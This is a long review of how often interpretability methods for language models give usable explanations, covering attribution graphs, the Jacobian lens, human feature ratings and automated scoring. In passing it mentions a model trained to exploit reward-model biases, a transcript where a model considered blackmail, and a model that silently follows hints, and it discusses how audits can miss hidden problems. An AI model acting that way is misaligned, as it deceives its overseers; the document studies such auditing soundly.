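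Making the transcoder bigger reduces the reconstruction error but can make the features too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. Researchers deal with this by grouping related features by hand, which takes time and probably loses information. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to automate the grouping using features' responses to a set of test prompts. Its simplified graphs averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, but these averages cover only two circuits, both about capital cities, which is too few to estimate how often the method would work.

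Failures that look like successes may be the most worrying. A transcoder could reproduce the MLP outputs perfectly on its training data but compute them differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder collapses the repeated "Copenhagen" steps into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But if the original model does rely on this repeated reinforcement, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model works.

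To see how often the graphs diverge from the original model, the researchers compared the graphs' predictions with the effects of interventions in that model. When they switched off one feature, the graph's estimate of its influence on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also made the same disturbance in the original model and in the corrected substitute that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. These results are reasonably good evidence for short links in a graph, but much weaker evidence for a long chain of them.

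In their intervention tests, Lindsey and colleagues hold activity at preset values up to a chosen layer. They warn that direct effects before that layer are guaranteed to match the graph, so a match there is not evidence that the graph is right. They give most weight to whether the model's final output changes as predicted.

Researchers could avoid the substitute by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoders do, and builds a circuit-tracing method on them. This removes the reconstruction error, but people may still be unable to interpret the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had also tried neurons, keeping only those above an activity threshold, and found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on their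 measures. The two groups used different methods, so their results don't show which units would give a usable explanation more often.

### Returning to the prompts that attention had spoiled

Four months after the original papers, some of the same researchers returned to the Aunt Sally and multiple-choice prompts in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They say that attribution graphs had been useless for many prompts because they left out how the model chose where to attend, which was the crux of the computation.

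Their remedy uses the fact that an attention score is a product. If x is the model's activity at the token doing the looking and y is its activity at an earlier token, then a head's score for that pair is xᵀWy, where W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. A sparse autoencoder can write x as a sum of features aᵢvᵢ and y as a sum of features bⱼvⱼ, plus bias and error terms. The score then becomes

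xᵀWy = Σ aᵢbⱼ(vᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms involving biases and errors.

Each term in the sum is the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score. A hundred active features on each side would give 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest. They also calculate how much each attention head contributed to each connection in the graph to find which heads to examine.

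On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" attended partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from those heads' input at the first "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested generic names for aunts. On the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. The researchers tested this by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to the wrong options, and they report that the results supported the mechanism.

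These are real improvements on graphs that had explained almost nothing, but the method has limitations. A head's attention depends on how all the earlier tokens compare, so a high score for one token doesn't fully explain why the head attended to it rather than the others. Researchers still have to look by hand for features that reduced attention to a token. The new graphs also use a series of sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, partly because the alternatives accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated. As a result, connections through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

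Kamath and colleagues call their examples first attempts at applying the method. They chose prompts on which attention was the known problem, so the examples can't show how far the one-in-four success rate would rise on a mixed set. It might rise a lot if frozen attention caused most of the original failures, but fixing attention alone would help less if many of those prompts also failed because of error nodes or overly narrow features.

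### Checking an example on fifteen more prompts

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) present a showpiece circuit and then count how often circuit tracing gives a usable explanation. They built a small language model meant to be easy to interpret and trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The model has five layers, each with 8,192 MLP neurons, of which only eight can be active at each token.

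Their main example is "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model completes with "eat" at a probability of 0.98. To find a circuit, they ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and searched for a small group that could reproduce it. Their measure of success is faithfulness:

F = P(answer with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero) / P(answer in the full model).

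Eleven neurons were enough to reach F = 0.95. In the reverse test, the researchers set those eleven to zero and left the rest unchanged. The probability of "eat" fell to about a fifth of its original value, so neurons outside the circuit could still contribute to the prediction.

The researchers then repeated the search on 15 more prompts. On 14 of them, a circuit of no more than 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, and the median size was 12 neurons. Adding the original example gives 15 out of 16, but the researchers chose that example for display, so 14 out of 15 is the fairer estimate. If the 15 prompts were a random sample of the children's stories, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 68 to nearly 100 per cent. This interval is wide, but it rules out the possibility that the eleven-neuron circuit was a rare success.

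The difference between this 93 per cent and the earlier 25 per cent does not show that one method is nearly four times as good, because both the models and the standards differ. The sparse model is tiny and its design forces it to use few neurons, with at most 400 active on a ten-token prompt. Haiku is a commercial model that was not designed to be readable. For the sparse model, a computer can check whether a group of neurons reproduces a probability, and the search picks neurons for that purpose. This does not establish whether a person can understand what those neurons are doing, which is closer to what Lindsey and colleagues meant by satisfying insight. Other studies could still use the same procedure, which took little extra work once the search program existed and gives readers a stated standard, a number of attempts and one acknowledged failure.

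### Tools that put activity into words

Newer tools for studying single prompts often try to show which concepts the model is using instead of tracing a circuit. An early version, the logit lens, takes the activity at a middle layer and uses the model's final step to turn it into scores for possible next tokens. This produces a ranked list of words, which tends to be unreadable in earlier layers, where the model stores information in a different form.

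Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they measure how a small change in activity would affect the activity near the end of the model, at the same token and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. They then multiply the layer's activity by this average effect and apply the model's final step, which gives the words that the activity tends to make the model say, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", these words at intermediate layers include "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

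To test whether the model was using such a concept, the researchers replaced its direction with another concept's. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step factual questions and randomly chosen replacements, and counted a success when the model's first choice became the answer that fitted the replacement. In a second test, they applied the same swap to different questions about one subject, such as a country's capital, language and continent. This test covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers.

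| Test of the Jacobian lens | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the hidden step, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 54% |
| Swap the hidden step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| Swap the hidden step, Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| Swap the subject across 16 kinds of question | 192 | 40% |
| The same, with a swap of double strength | 192 | 53% |

These rates are much easier to interpret than "satisfying insight" because each has a stated number of attempts and a standard that needs no judgement. With 50 attempts, a rate of 70 per cent has a confidence interval of about 56 to 81 per cent. But the researchers knew which concept to look for in every test, and the concepts in the first test were all single tokens, advantages that someone investigating an unfamiliar behaviour does not have.

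Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, and they mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers in some other part of its activity, or that the lens may have the wrong directions for them. As with the poems, a low success rate could be due to either the model or the tool.

The basic lens handles longer words poorly because it has only one direction per token. In a transcript where the model considered blackmail, for example, the lens could only show "black". The researchers therefore built a version with directions for about 12,700 common words, including words that span several tokens. The original lens did much worse on questions whose hidden step was a longer word than on those where it was a single-token word, while the new version did about equally well on both. However,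 when the model's next word was in the new vocabulary, the new version ranked it in the top ten only 67 per cent of the time. A third version trains another model to describe the activity in short phrases. On text from Haiku 4.5's own replies, these phrases accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in activity on average, after a statistical adjustment. The other 69 per cent may still matter, even when a phrase is as vivid as "blackmail him by revealing".

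None of these numbers measures how often an ordinary reading makes sense. Gurnee and colleagues say that readings in the middle layers typically do, though there are some they "cannot make sense of". They haven't measured this systematically. In roughly the first third of the model, the readings are mostly noise. To measure the rate, people could judge whether each list of words was relevant for a random sample of tokens and layers.

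Anthropic asked for a public review of the work, and *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that the reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and asks for more data on its reliability and false positives. The ten top words at each of 25 layers make 250 words for a single token, or 25,000 for a 100-token prompt, so some are likely to look suspicious by chance.

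A reader replied to the review with one such test, using a smaller Qwen model known to follow hints silently. The reader fixed the plan in advance. As a detector of this behaviour, the lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set. On control cases without the behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader counts as chance. This is one informal test on one model, but it checks whether the lens adds anything to reading the transcript, which is what an auditor would want to know.

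How well the method works may also depend on the model. *J-Lens*, an attempted replication on GPT-2, found that the older logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how their findings change with model size. Results also depend on the measure. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparisons, the Jacobian lens was the best of three methods at recovering known intermediate concepts and the worst at predicting the next token.

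### What a clean result is worth

A success rate matters most when somebody wants to draw a conclusion from finding nothing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden problem. An auditor uses a method that has a 25 per cent chance of revealing the problem if it exists and never raises a false alarm. The method finds nothing. The probability that the model has the problem is now

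P(problem | nothing found) = (0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 0.075 / 0.975 ≈ 7.7%.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the problem and the audit would catch 25 of them. The other 75 would be among the 975 that passed. A clean result therefore reduces the risk from 10 per cent to about 7.7 per cent. If the audit had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the problem, a clean result would reduce the risk to about 1.1 per cent.

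The 25 per cent here is only an illustration, because Lindsey and colleagues did not measure a detection rate. The share of prompts that gave them insight could differ greatly from the share of hidden problems they would catch. Some problems may be easier to find than a typical mechanism. In the model trained to please reward models, the features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation they looked at, including ones unrelated to the biases. Other problems may appear only on prompts that no auditor thinks to try.

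Their conclusion about safety nevertheless roughly matches the arithmetic. They say there is a very significant likelihood that their method would miss the important computation. In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, they think failing to find a problem would support only a "very modest update" towards safety. Gurnee and colleagues are similarly cautious about the Jacobian lens. In one experiment, they swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" while the model was working with a Spanish passage. This changed its answers to questions about the language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A harmful behaviour that had become equally automatic might also bypass the activity that the lens can read.

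Repeating the audit helps only if the attempts fail for different reasons. Ten independent attempts, each with a 25 per cent chance of finding the problem, would reduce the risk from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. But if the problem depends on attention and the method can't explain attention, all ten attempts will miss it, so the repeats provide no further evidence.

False alarms would also make an alarm weaker evidence that a model has the problem. If the method flagged 5 per cent of the 900 models without the problem, that would be 45 false alarms alongside the 25 models it correctly caught. Only about 36 per cent of the alarms would be real, so the auditor would need another way to check each one.

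## Human ratings of randomly sampled features

Features are easier to sample than prompts, because a sparse autoencoder has a numbered dictionary of them. Researchers can draw some at random, ask people whether each one makes sense, and report the share that does. In studies that have done this, people could usually make sense of most of the features that were active at all. But the share depends a lot on the raters' standard and on which features the researchers leave out.

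### How a blinded rating study works

A typical study starts by randomly sampling features from each autoencoder. To compare methods, the researchers mix the features together and hide which method, and ideally which layer, each one came from. The raters are often the researchers themselves, and without this blinding they might rate their own method more generously. For each feature, a rater looks at a dashboard with examples from the whole activation range, writes an explanation if one fits, and records whether the feature is interpretable (yes, maybe or no).

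Researchers at Anthropic used an early form of this design in 2023, on a language model with a single layer. One of them scored autoencoder features and ordinary neurons without knowing which was which. The 14-point scale covered the rater's confidence in the explanation, how well it fitted the examples and the feature's effect on the next word, and how specific it was. To avoid relying on the strongest examples, the group divided each activation range into 11 equal bands and scored 412 bands separately, taken from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't even form a hypothesis, while the median feature band scored 12. At least half of the feature bands therefore scored above 8, which the group regarded as quite interpretable.

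The same group also had people rate features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and these features scored worse. This is somewhat reassuring, because Heap and colleagues found that automated scores can be about as high for random networks as for trained ones. A person looking across the whole activation range seems to notice a difference that the automated scores don't reflect.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simpler scale of yes, maybe and no. They tested whether the features of their gated autoencoder, which computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active, were as readable as those of a standard one. Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven raters judged 192 from Gemma-7B. Half the features came from each method. The raters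 saw them in random order, without knowing the method or the layer, except that a debugging problem let them know which Gemma features came from attention layers.

With no counted as 0, maybe as 1 and yes as 2, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average than standard ones, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated features are at least comparable to standard ones, which seems right. But the difference does not give a success rate for either method, because the same gap could occur whether most of their features were readable or most were not.

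A follow-up, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), compared gated autoencoders with two other kinds on the model Gemma 2 9B. TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, and JumpReLU autoencoders ignore a feature until its activity passes a learned threshold. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, for a total of 405 ratings. They saw dashboards covering the full activation range and said whether the feature was mostly "monosemantic", meaning that it stands for one thing.

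All three kinds got similar ratings, but with 135 ratings per kind, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points. It also provides little evidence about any single autoencoder, since even five yeses out of five would be compatible with a true rate of about 57 per cent.

### Thirty features per layer

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) is the best of these studies for a plain success rate with a stated denominator. The researchers trained autoencoders on the output of attention layers, including all 12 in GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model. Two of them then looked together at 30 randomly drawn live features from each layer. Their standard was fairly strict, and a feature passed if they could see a clear explanation for it, for example a pattern that held in all 20 of its strongest examples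 and in a random selection of weaker ones.

The share of features that passed averaged 80 per cent, ranging from 60 per cent at layer 8 to 97 per cent at layers 0, 2 and 4. It was 66 per cent for the one layer tested in Gemma-2B, a larger model.

Thirty features is a small sample, and Kissane and colleagues give a confidence interval for every layer. A common way to calculate one is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed share, n is the number of features and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval is

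(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With 24 features out of 30, p is 0.8. The interval is centred on 0.766 with a margin of 0.139, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 63 to 90 per cent. Kissane and colleagues used a more cautious method that gives 61 to 92 per cent. The table shows the Wilson interval for several of their samples.

| Sample | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
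|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 29 of 30 | 83–99% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | 24 of 30 | 63–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 18 of 30 | 42–75% |
| GPT-2 Small, all 12 layers | 288 of 360 | 76–84% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 20 of 30 | 49–81% |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many features. Estimating the rate for a single layer to within five percentage points would take roughly 250 features.

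Some of the spread between layers is due to chance. If every layer had a true rate of 80 per cent, the best and worst of twelve samples this size would typically differ by about 24 points. The observed gap was 37 points, and the intervals for layers 4 and 8 don't overlap, so the layers probably differ. The gap between layer 8 at 60 per cent and layer 9 at 77 per cent could easily be chance. The lower figure for Gemma-2B could easily be chance too, so it is weak evidence that features get harder to read in larger models.

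A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for raters who are too generous or too strict. Kissane and colleagues expect some errors in both directions. The two raters worked together, so the study didn't measure how often they would have disagreed. They were also rating their own autoencoders, with no decoy features from a randomised network mixed in to check their judgement. But Kissane and colleagues published the dashboards for 30 random features per layer, so readers can redo those ratings.

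### Which features the rate leaves out

Kissane and colleagues state that they excluded dead features from the denominator. If a fifth of all features were dead, 80 per cent of the live features would be 64 per cent of the total (0.8 × 0.8).

The correction for dead features can be much larger. In *Jumping Ahead*, the original training recipe for gated autoencoders left about 40 per cent of features dead at layer 20, which would lower a success rate of 80 per cent to 48 per cent. The earlier gated study lists autoencoders with between about 1 per cent and 100 per cent of their features alive. The worst had about 2,100 live features out of 196,608, so even if people could interpret all the live ones, the success rate per dictionary entry would be about 1 per cent.

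Leaving out dead features is reasonable for judging whether the features at work in a model make sense. It is less fair for comparing training methods, because a method could look better simply if its most confusing features die.

Researchers also use different cut-offs for calling a feature dead. Kissane and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never activates in 100,000 inputs, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the JumpReLU study, use a cut-off of one token in 10 million. The 2023 study excluded 168 features that never activated on its 100 million examples and another 292 that activated on fewer than one in a million, together 11 per cent of the dictionary. The researchers had found that almost none of the very rare features were interpretable, so excluding them probably raised the scores.

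Features that are active very often cause the opposite problem, because there are so few of them that a random sample usually misses them. In *Jumping Ahead*, fewer than 0.06 per cent of features were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. Suppose an autoencoder with 131,072 features has 70 like this. A random sample of 135 features would probably include none of them, yet on average at least seven would be active at each token, or about 5 per cent of the total if 150 features are active at once. Someone trying to explain a particular output would therefore often find features that the study had not rated. A study could instead sample from the features active at randomly chosen tokens, but its ratings would then describe the features active at a typical token rather than the dictionary as a whole.

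Some recent papers sample features at random from a list they have already filtered. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies a model for searching medical texts, asked five medical experts to predict from a feature's description whether it would activate on a passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, or 90 per cent. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result is decent evidence that the best descriptions are meaningful to doctors and almost no evidence about the typical feature. *ScopeSAE* (2026) draws 100 features at random from what it calls the pool of interpretable features, those that pass its filters for activation strength and number of contexts. To judge the whole dictionary from the average score, a reader would need to know how many features failed the filters.

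Filtering features by how often they are active can matter as much. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, drew its main sample from features of low to middling frequency. It reports that the researchers first tried a high-frequency band, where almost no feature was clearly interpretable. Two honest random samples from one autoencoder can therefore give very different rates of interpretable features.

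### The intruder test

A yes from a rater may only mean that the examples seemed to have something in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a test with a correct answer. The participant sees five short texts with some words highlighted. Four of the texts activate the feature, and the participant has to pick the fifth, the intruder, which does not. Someone who sees no pattern will be right 20 per cent of the time, so the test has a known score for guessing, which yes-or-no ratings lack.

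The four activating texts all come from the same decile of the feature's activations, ranked by strength. Participants don't know which decile. They also see the features in a random order, so that they have less chance to learn about a feature from one question and use that knowledge on the next.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent when the texts came from the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent. One in seven scored below 30 per cent, and Paulo and Belrose treat those features as not interpretable.

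The 65 per cent is the share of correct answers rather than of interpretable features, and it includes some lucky guesses. If participants either saw the pattern or guessed blindly, they saw it in about 56 per cent of the trials, because 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.2 ≈ 0.65.

The scores for single features are also noisy, because a person mostly saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts for each one. With ten sets, someone who was guessing would get at least three right about a third of the time, which would keep the feature out of the bottom group. The true share of unreadable features may therefore be somewhat higher than one in seven. A feature that people can read 70 per cent of the time would also score above 80 per cent in about one in seven runs of ten sets.

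A feature can also pass the test without anybody knowing what it means. The "coff" feature, which Ronge and colleagues found labelled "references to coffee", would probably do well because "coff" is easy to spot among the highlighted words. Paulo and Belrose don't see this as a flaw, because they wanted to separate whether a feature has a recognisable pattern from whether someone has described it correctly.

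### What counts as a success

These results range from 56 to 97 per cent, but they come from different models and different parts of those models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Even for a single set of features, the rate can change a lot depending on what counts as success.

The success rate depends on whether a paper counts "maybe" as a success. Suppose that raters say yes to 50 features, maybe to 25 and no to 25. The success rate is 50 per cent if only yes counts and 75 per cent if maybe counts too. Averaging the answers on a scale from 0 to 2 gives 1.25, but this doesn't show how many features got each answer. An average of 1 could mean that raters said maybe to every feature, or yes to half and no to the other half. Papers can avoid the problem by reporting all three counts.

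Results also depend on the range of activations from which the examples are drawn. In the intruder test, restricting the examples to the highest deciles raised accuracy by 13 points with no change to the features or the participants. The gated study asked its raters to find an explanation "in particular" for the strongest examples, while the JumpReLU study and Kissane and colleagues also showed weaker ones. All else being equal, the gated study's standard was easier to meet. Ignoring weak activations may be fine if only strong ones have much effect on the output, but anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm also needs to know what activates it weakly.

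Kissane and colleagues tested their featured example far more thoroughly than their random features. The example is a feature that predicts "board" when the current word was followed by "board" earlier in the text. They wrote a program to detect that pattern and compared its output with the feature's activity. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the program detected the pattern but the feature was inactive, and they checked all of them by hand. They also built prompts to test rival explanations. For the random features, the 80 per cent means that two people saw a clear pattern on a dashboard, and some of those patterns would presumably not hold up under the tests applied to the "board" feature.

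The number of features that pass an intruder test depends on the pass mark. The Boltz-1 study ran an automated intruder test on 141 features, with 24 to 54 trials each. If a feature passes whenever its score beats guessing at the usual 0.05 level, 61 features (43 per cent) pass. A feature with 54 trials then needs only 17 correct answers. The study instead required at least half the answers to be correct, or 27 out of 54, which can only lower the count. Beating chance shows that a feature has some pattern, but a person who misses the intruder two times in three hardly understands it.

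Raters also differ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found some evidence in the gated study that their raters applied different standards, though different people had rated different mixes of features. Two people who took the intruder test on the same 40 features agreed well, with a correlation of 0.87 between their scores. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 features without seeing each other's answers or the automated scores. For 37 of the 40, they agreed on whether the explanation passed. Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

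That is high agreement for such a subjective question, and it suggests that a written rubric and a clear pass mark help raters agree. Both raters could still be wrong, though, if the same examples misled them.

Human ratings from 2026 mostly have a supporting role. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) keeps the classic design, with 100 random features from a vision model and hidden method names, but its four human and two AI raters compare ways of visualizing features. *C²R* (2026) recruited three people to check a language model's scores on 30 features, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave the blinded dashboards to language models instead of people. Rating by hand is slow, so this is understandable, but the older studies, on older and mostly small models, remain the main source of human success rates for randomly drawn features.

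A rater can also give a correct explanation that is too vague to be much use. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examined 722 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand in two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 101 features were labelled "plural nouns". The success rate is 100 per cent if a feature only needs a label, because the collection contains only labelled features, but 18 per cent if no other feature can share that label. Sharing a label isn't always a mistake, since a model may well track plural nouns in several layers. But someone who wanted to switch off one of those 101 features couldn't tell from the label what would change.

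## Automated scores for whole sets of features

People can rate a few hundred features in a study, but one autoencoder can have more than 100,000. Researchers therefore use language models to write a description of each feature and then test it. This makes it practical to score every feature, so nobody has to select a sample. But researchers still choose the measure of success, the pass mark and which features to leave out, and each choice can greatly change the success rate.

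### How a model writes and scores a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for interpreting features. It first runs 10 million tokens of text through the model under study and records where each feature is active. For each feature, a second language model, the explainer, then receives 40 short passages that activate it, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The explainer writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Describing a million features with this pipeline would cost about $200.

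Next, another language model, the scorer, gets the description without the activations and tries to predict where the feature is active. In simulation scoring, it predicts a strength for every token in a passage. If sₜ is the predicted strength at token t, aₜ is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages, the score is the correlation

Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √(Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)²).

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activity, and 0 means they are no help.

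Detection scoring is easier because the scorer only has to say which passages activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues use 100 passages that do and 100 that don't. They take ten of the activating passages from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, so that the test doesn't depend only on the strongest examples. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5. A variant called fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage and asks whether the marked tokens fit the description. Both methods cost at least five times less than simulation.

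### Every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues were the first to do this on a large scale, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write and score a description for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), the average simulation score was 0.15, a correlation at which the predictions account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity.

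OpenAI researchers reported that over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3 per cent of the total) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. A later count put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent. Showing only ten of these neurons could have made the paper look very impressive, but the researchers released every description with its score. They told readers that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the high-scoring neurons were not very interesting.

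A neuron may score low because the explainer missed a pattern, the scorer misapplied a good description, or the neuron responds to several unrelated things, so the low rate doesn't show that 99 per cent of the neurons are meaningless. Descriptions written by people also scored low, though better than GPT-4's, so a weak explainer can't be the only reason.

Some of these failures are fixable. Bills and colleagues raised the scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its description. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando extend this approach in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), using an AI agent that proposes competing descriptions and writes new prompts to test them. They report better descriptions than a single attempt gives, so a success rate from 2023 is weak evidence of what current explainers could do with the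 same neurons.

Descriptions of high-scoring neurons can still be inaccurate. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, drew 300 neurons at random from those that scored at least 0.8. They read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits it and on nothing else, and they tested the claim on new sentences. On average, the neurons were active on only 64 per cent of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50 per cent of the text that activated them fitted. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

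The descriptions did far better than descriptions paired with random neurons, so they contained real information. But within this group, higher simulation scores did not go with more accurate descriptions (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would weaken any correlation, so the score may still be useful for telling good descriptions from terrible ones.

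Huang and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4 scored each description on just ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the mistake will show up about 0.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise the description can get a perfect score.

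### Choosing a metric and a pass mark

Autoencoder features score much better than neurons. For one autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions. They described the millions of features mentioned in their title, but compared methods on a test set of just over 500. A paper can describe a whole dictionary of features without reporting a success rate for it, so it helps to check whether a paper has done both.

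The scores don't always agree. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation between fuzzing and simulation was 0.75, but between detection and simulation it was 0.44. One feature, which the explainer described as web links containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. To do well on fuzzing, the scorer mostly had to tell links from other text, but for simulation it had to predict which part of the link would activate the feature, and the description didn't include that information.

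Paulo and colleagues also asked people to judge how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with about 0.6 for both simulation and detection. This is a reason to prefer fuzzing if a study can use only one score, but Paulo and colleagues recommend using several because each misses different mistakes.

Scores also depend on which passages the explainer is given. For a feature about food and leftovers, a description based on the strongest examples got a detection score of 0.89. A description based on examples of all strengths missed the pattern and was so vague that it scored 0.54. For a feature about buffers, the full range produced the better description, which scored 0.93 compared with 0.74 for the strongest examples. The full range also did better on average, but a study that used only the strongest examples for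 both writing and scoring would not have shown this.

All these scores test whether a description predicts where a feature is active. Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model more likely to write words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. When they scored descriptions of features' effects, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on average than features with high fuzzing scores. A success rate based on detection alone therefore counts some understandable features as failures.

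Turning scores into a success rate requires a pass mark. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) described and scored every feature in two autoencoders of about 32,000 features each. The average detection score was 0.72, with a quarter of the features below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. A pass mark of 0.62 would give a success rate of 75 per cent, and a pass mark of 0.80 would give 25 per cent, for the same features, descriptions and scorer. Paulo and Belrose reported the whole distribution, so readers can apply their own standard.

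A detection score can also make a description seem more accurate than it would be on ordinary text, because half of the test passages activate the feature. Most features are active on less than 0.1 per cent of ordinary text. Suppose that a scorer using a description correctly classifies 80 per cent of activating passages and 80 per cent of the others, which gives a detection score of 0.80. If someone used the same description to search a million ordinary passages, 1,000 of which activate the feature, the scorer would correctly flag 800 passages and wrongly flag 199,800. Only about 0.4 per cent of the flagged passages would activate the feature.

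A success rate also needs a randomised baseline. Researchers can randomise either the autoencoder or the model it is trained on. When Paulo and colleagues used an autoencoder with random weights, the median detection score fell to 0.54, close to guessing, which suggests that training the autoencoder matters. This result doesn't show that the model learned the concepts, because Heap and colleagues found that features from random language models scored about as well as features from trained ones. If 75 per cent of features pass in the trained model and 60 per cent pass in a random copy, the 75 per cent figure is misleading by itself.

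### Features that pass and still mislead

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, the study that found 101 features labelled "plural nouns", points out that ordinary scoring can't detect shared descriptions. The scorer tests one feature at a time, so two features that have the same description and are active on the same test passages must get the same score, and all 101 could pass.

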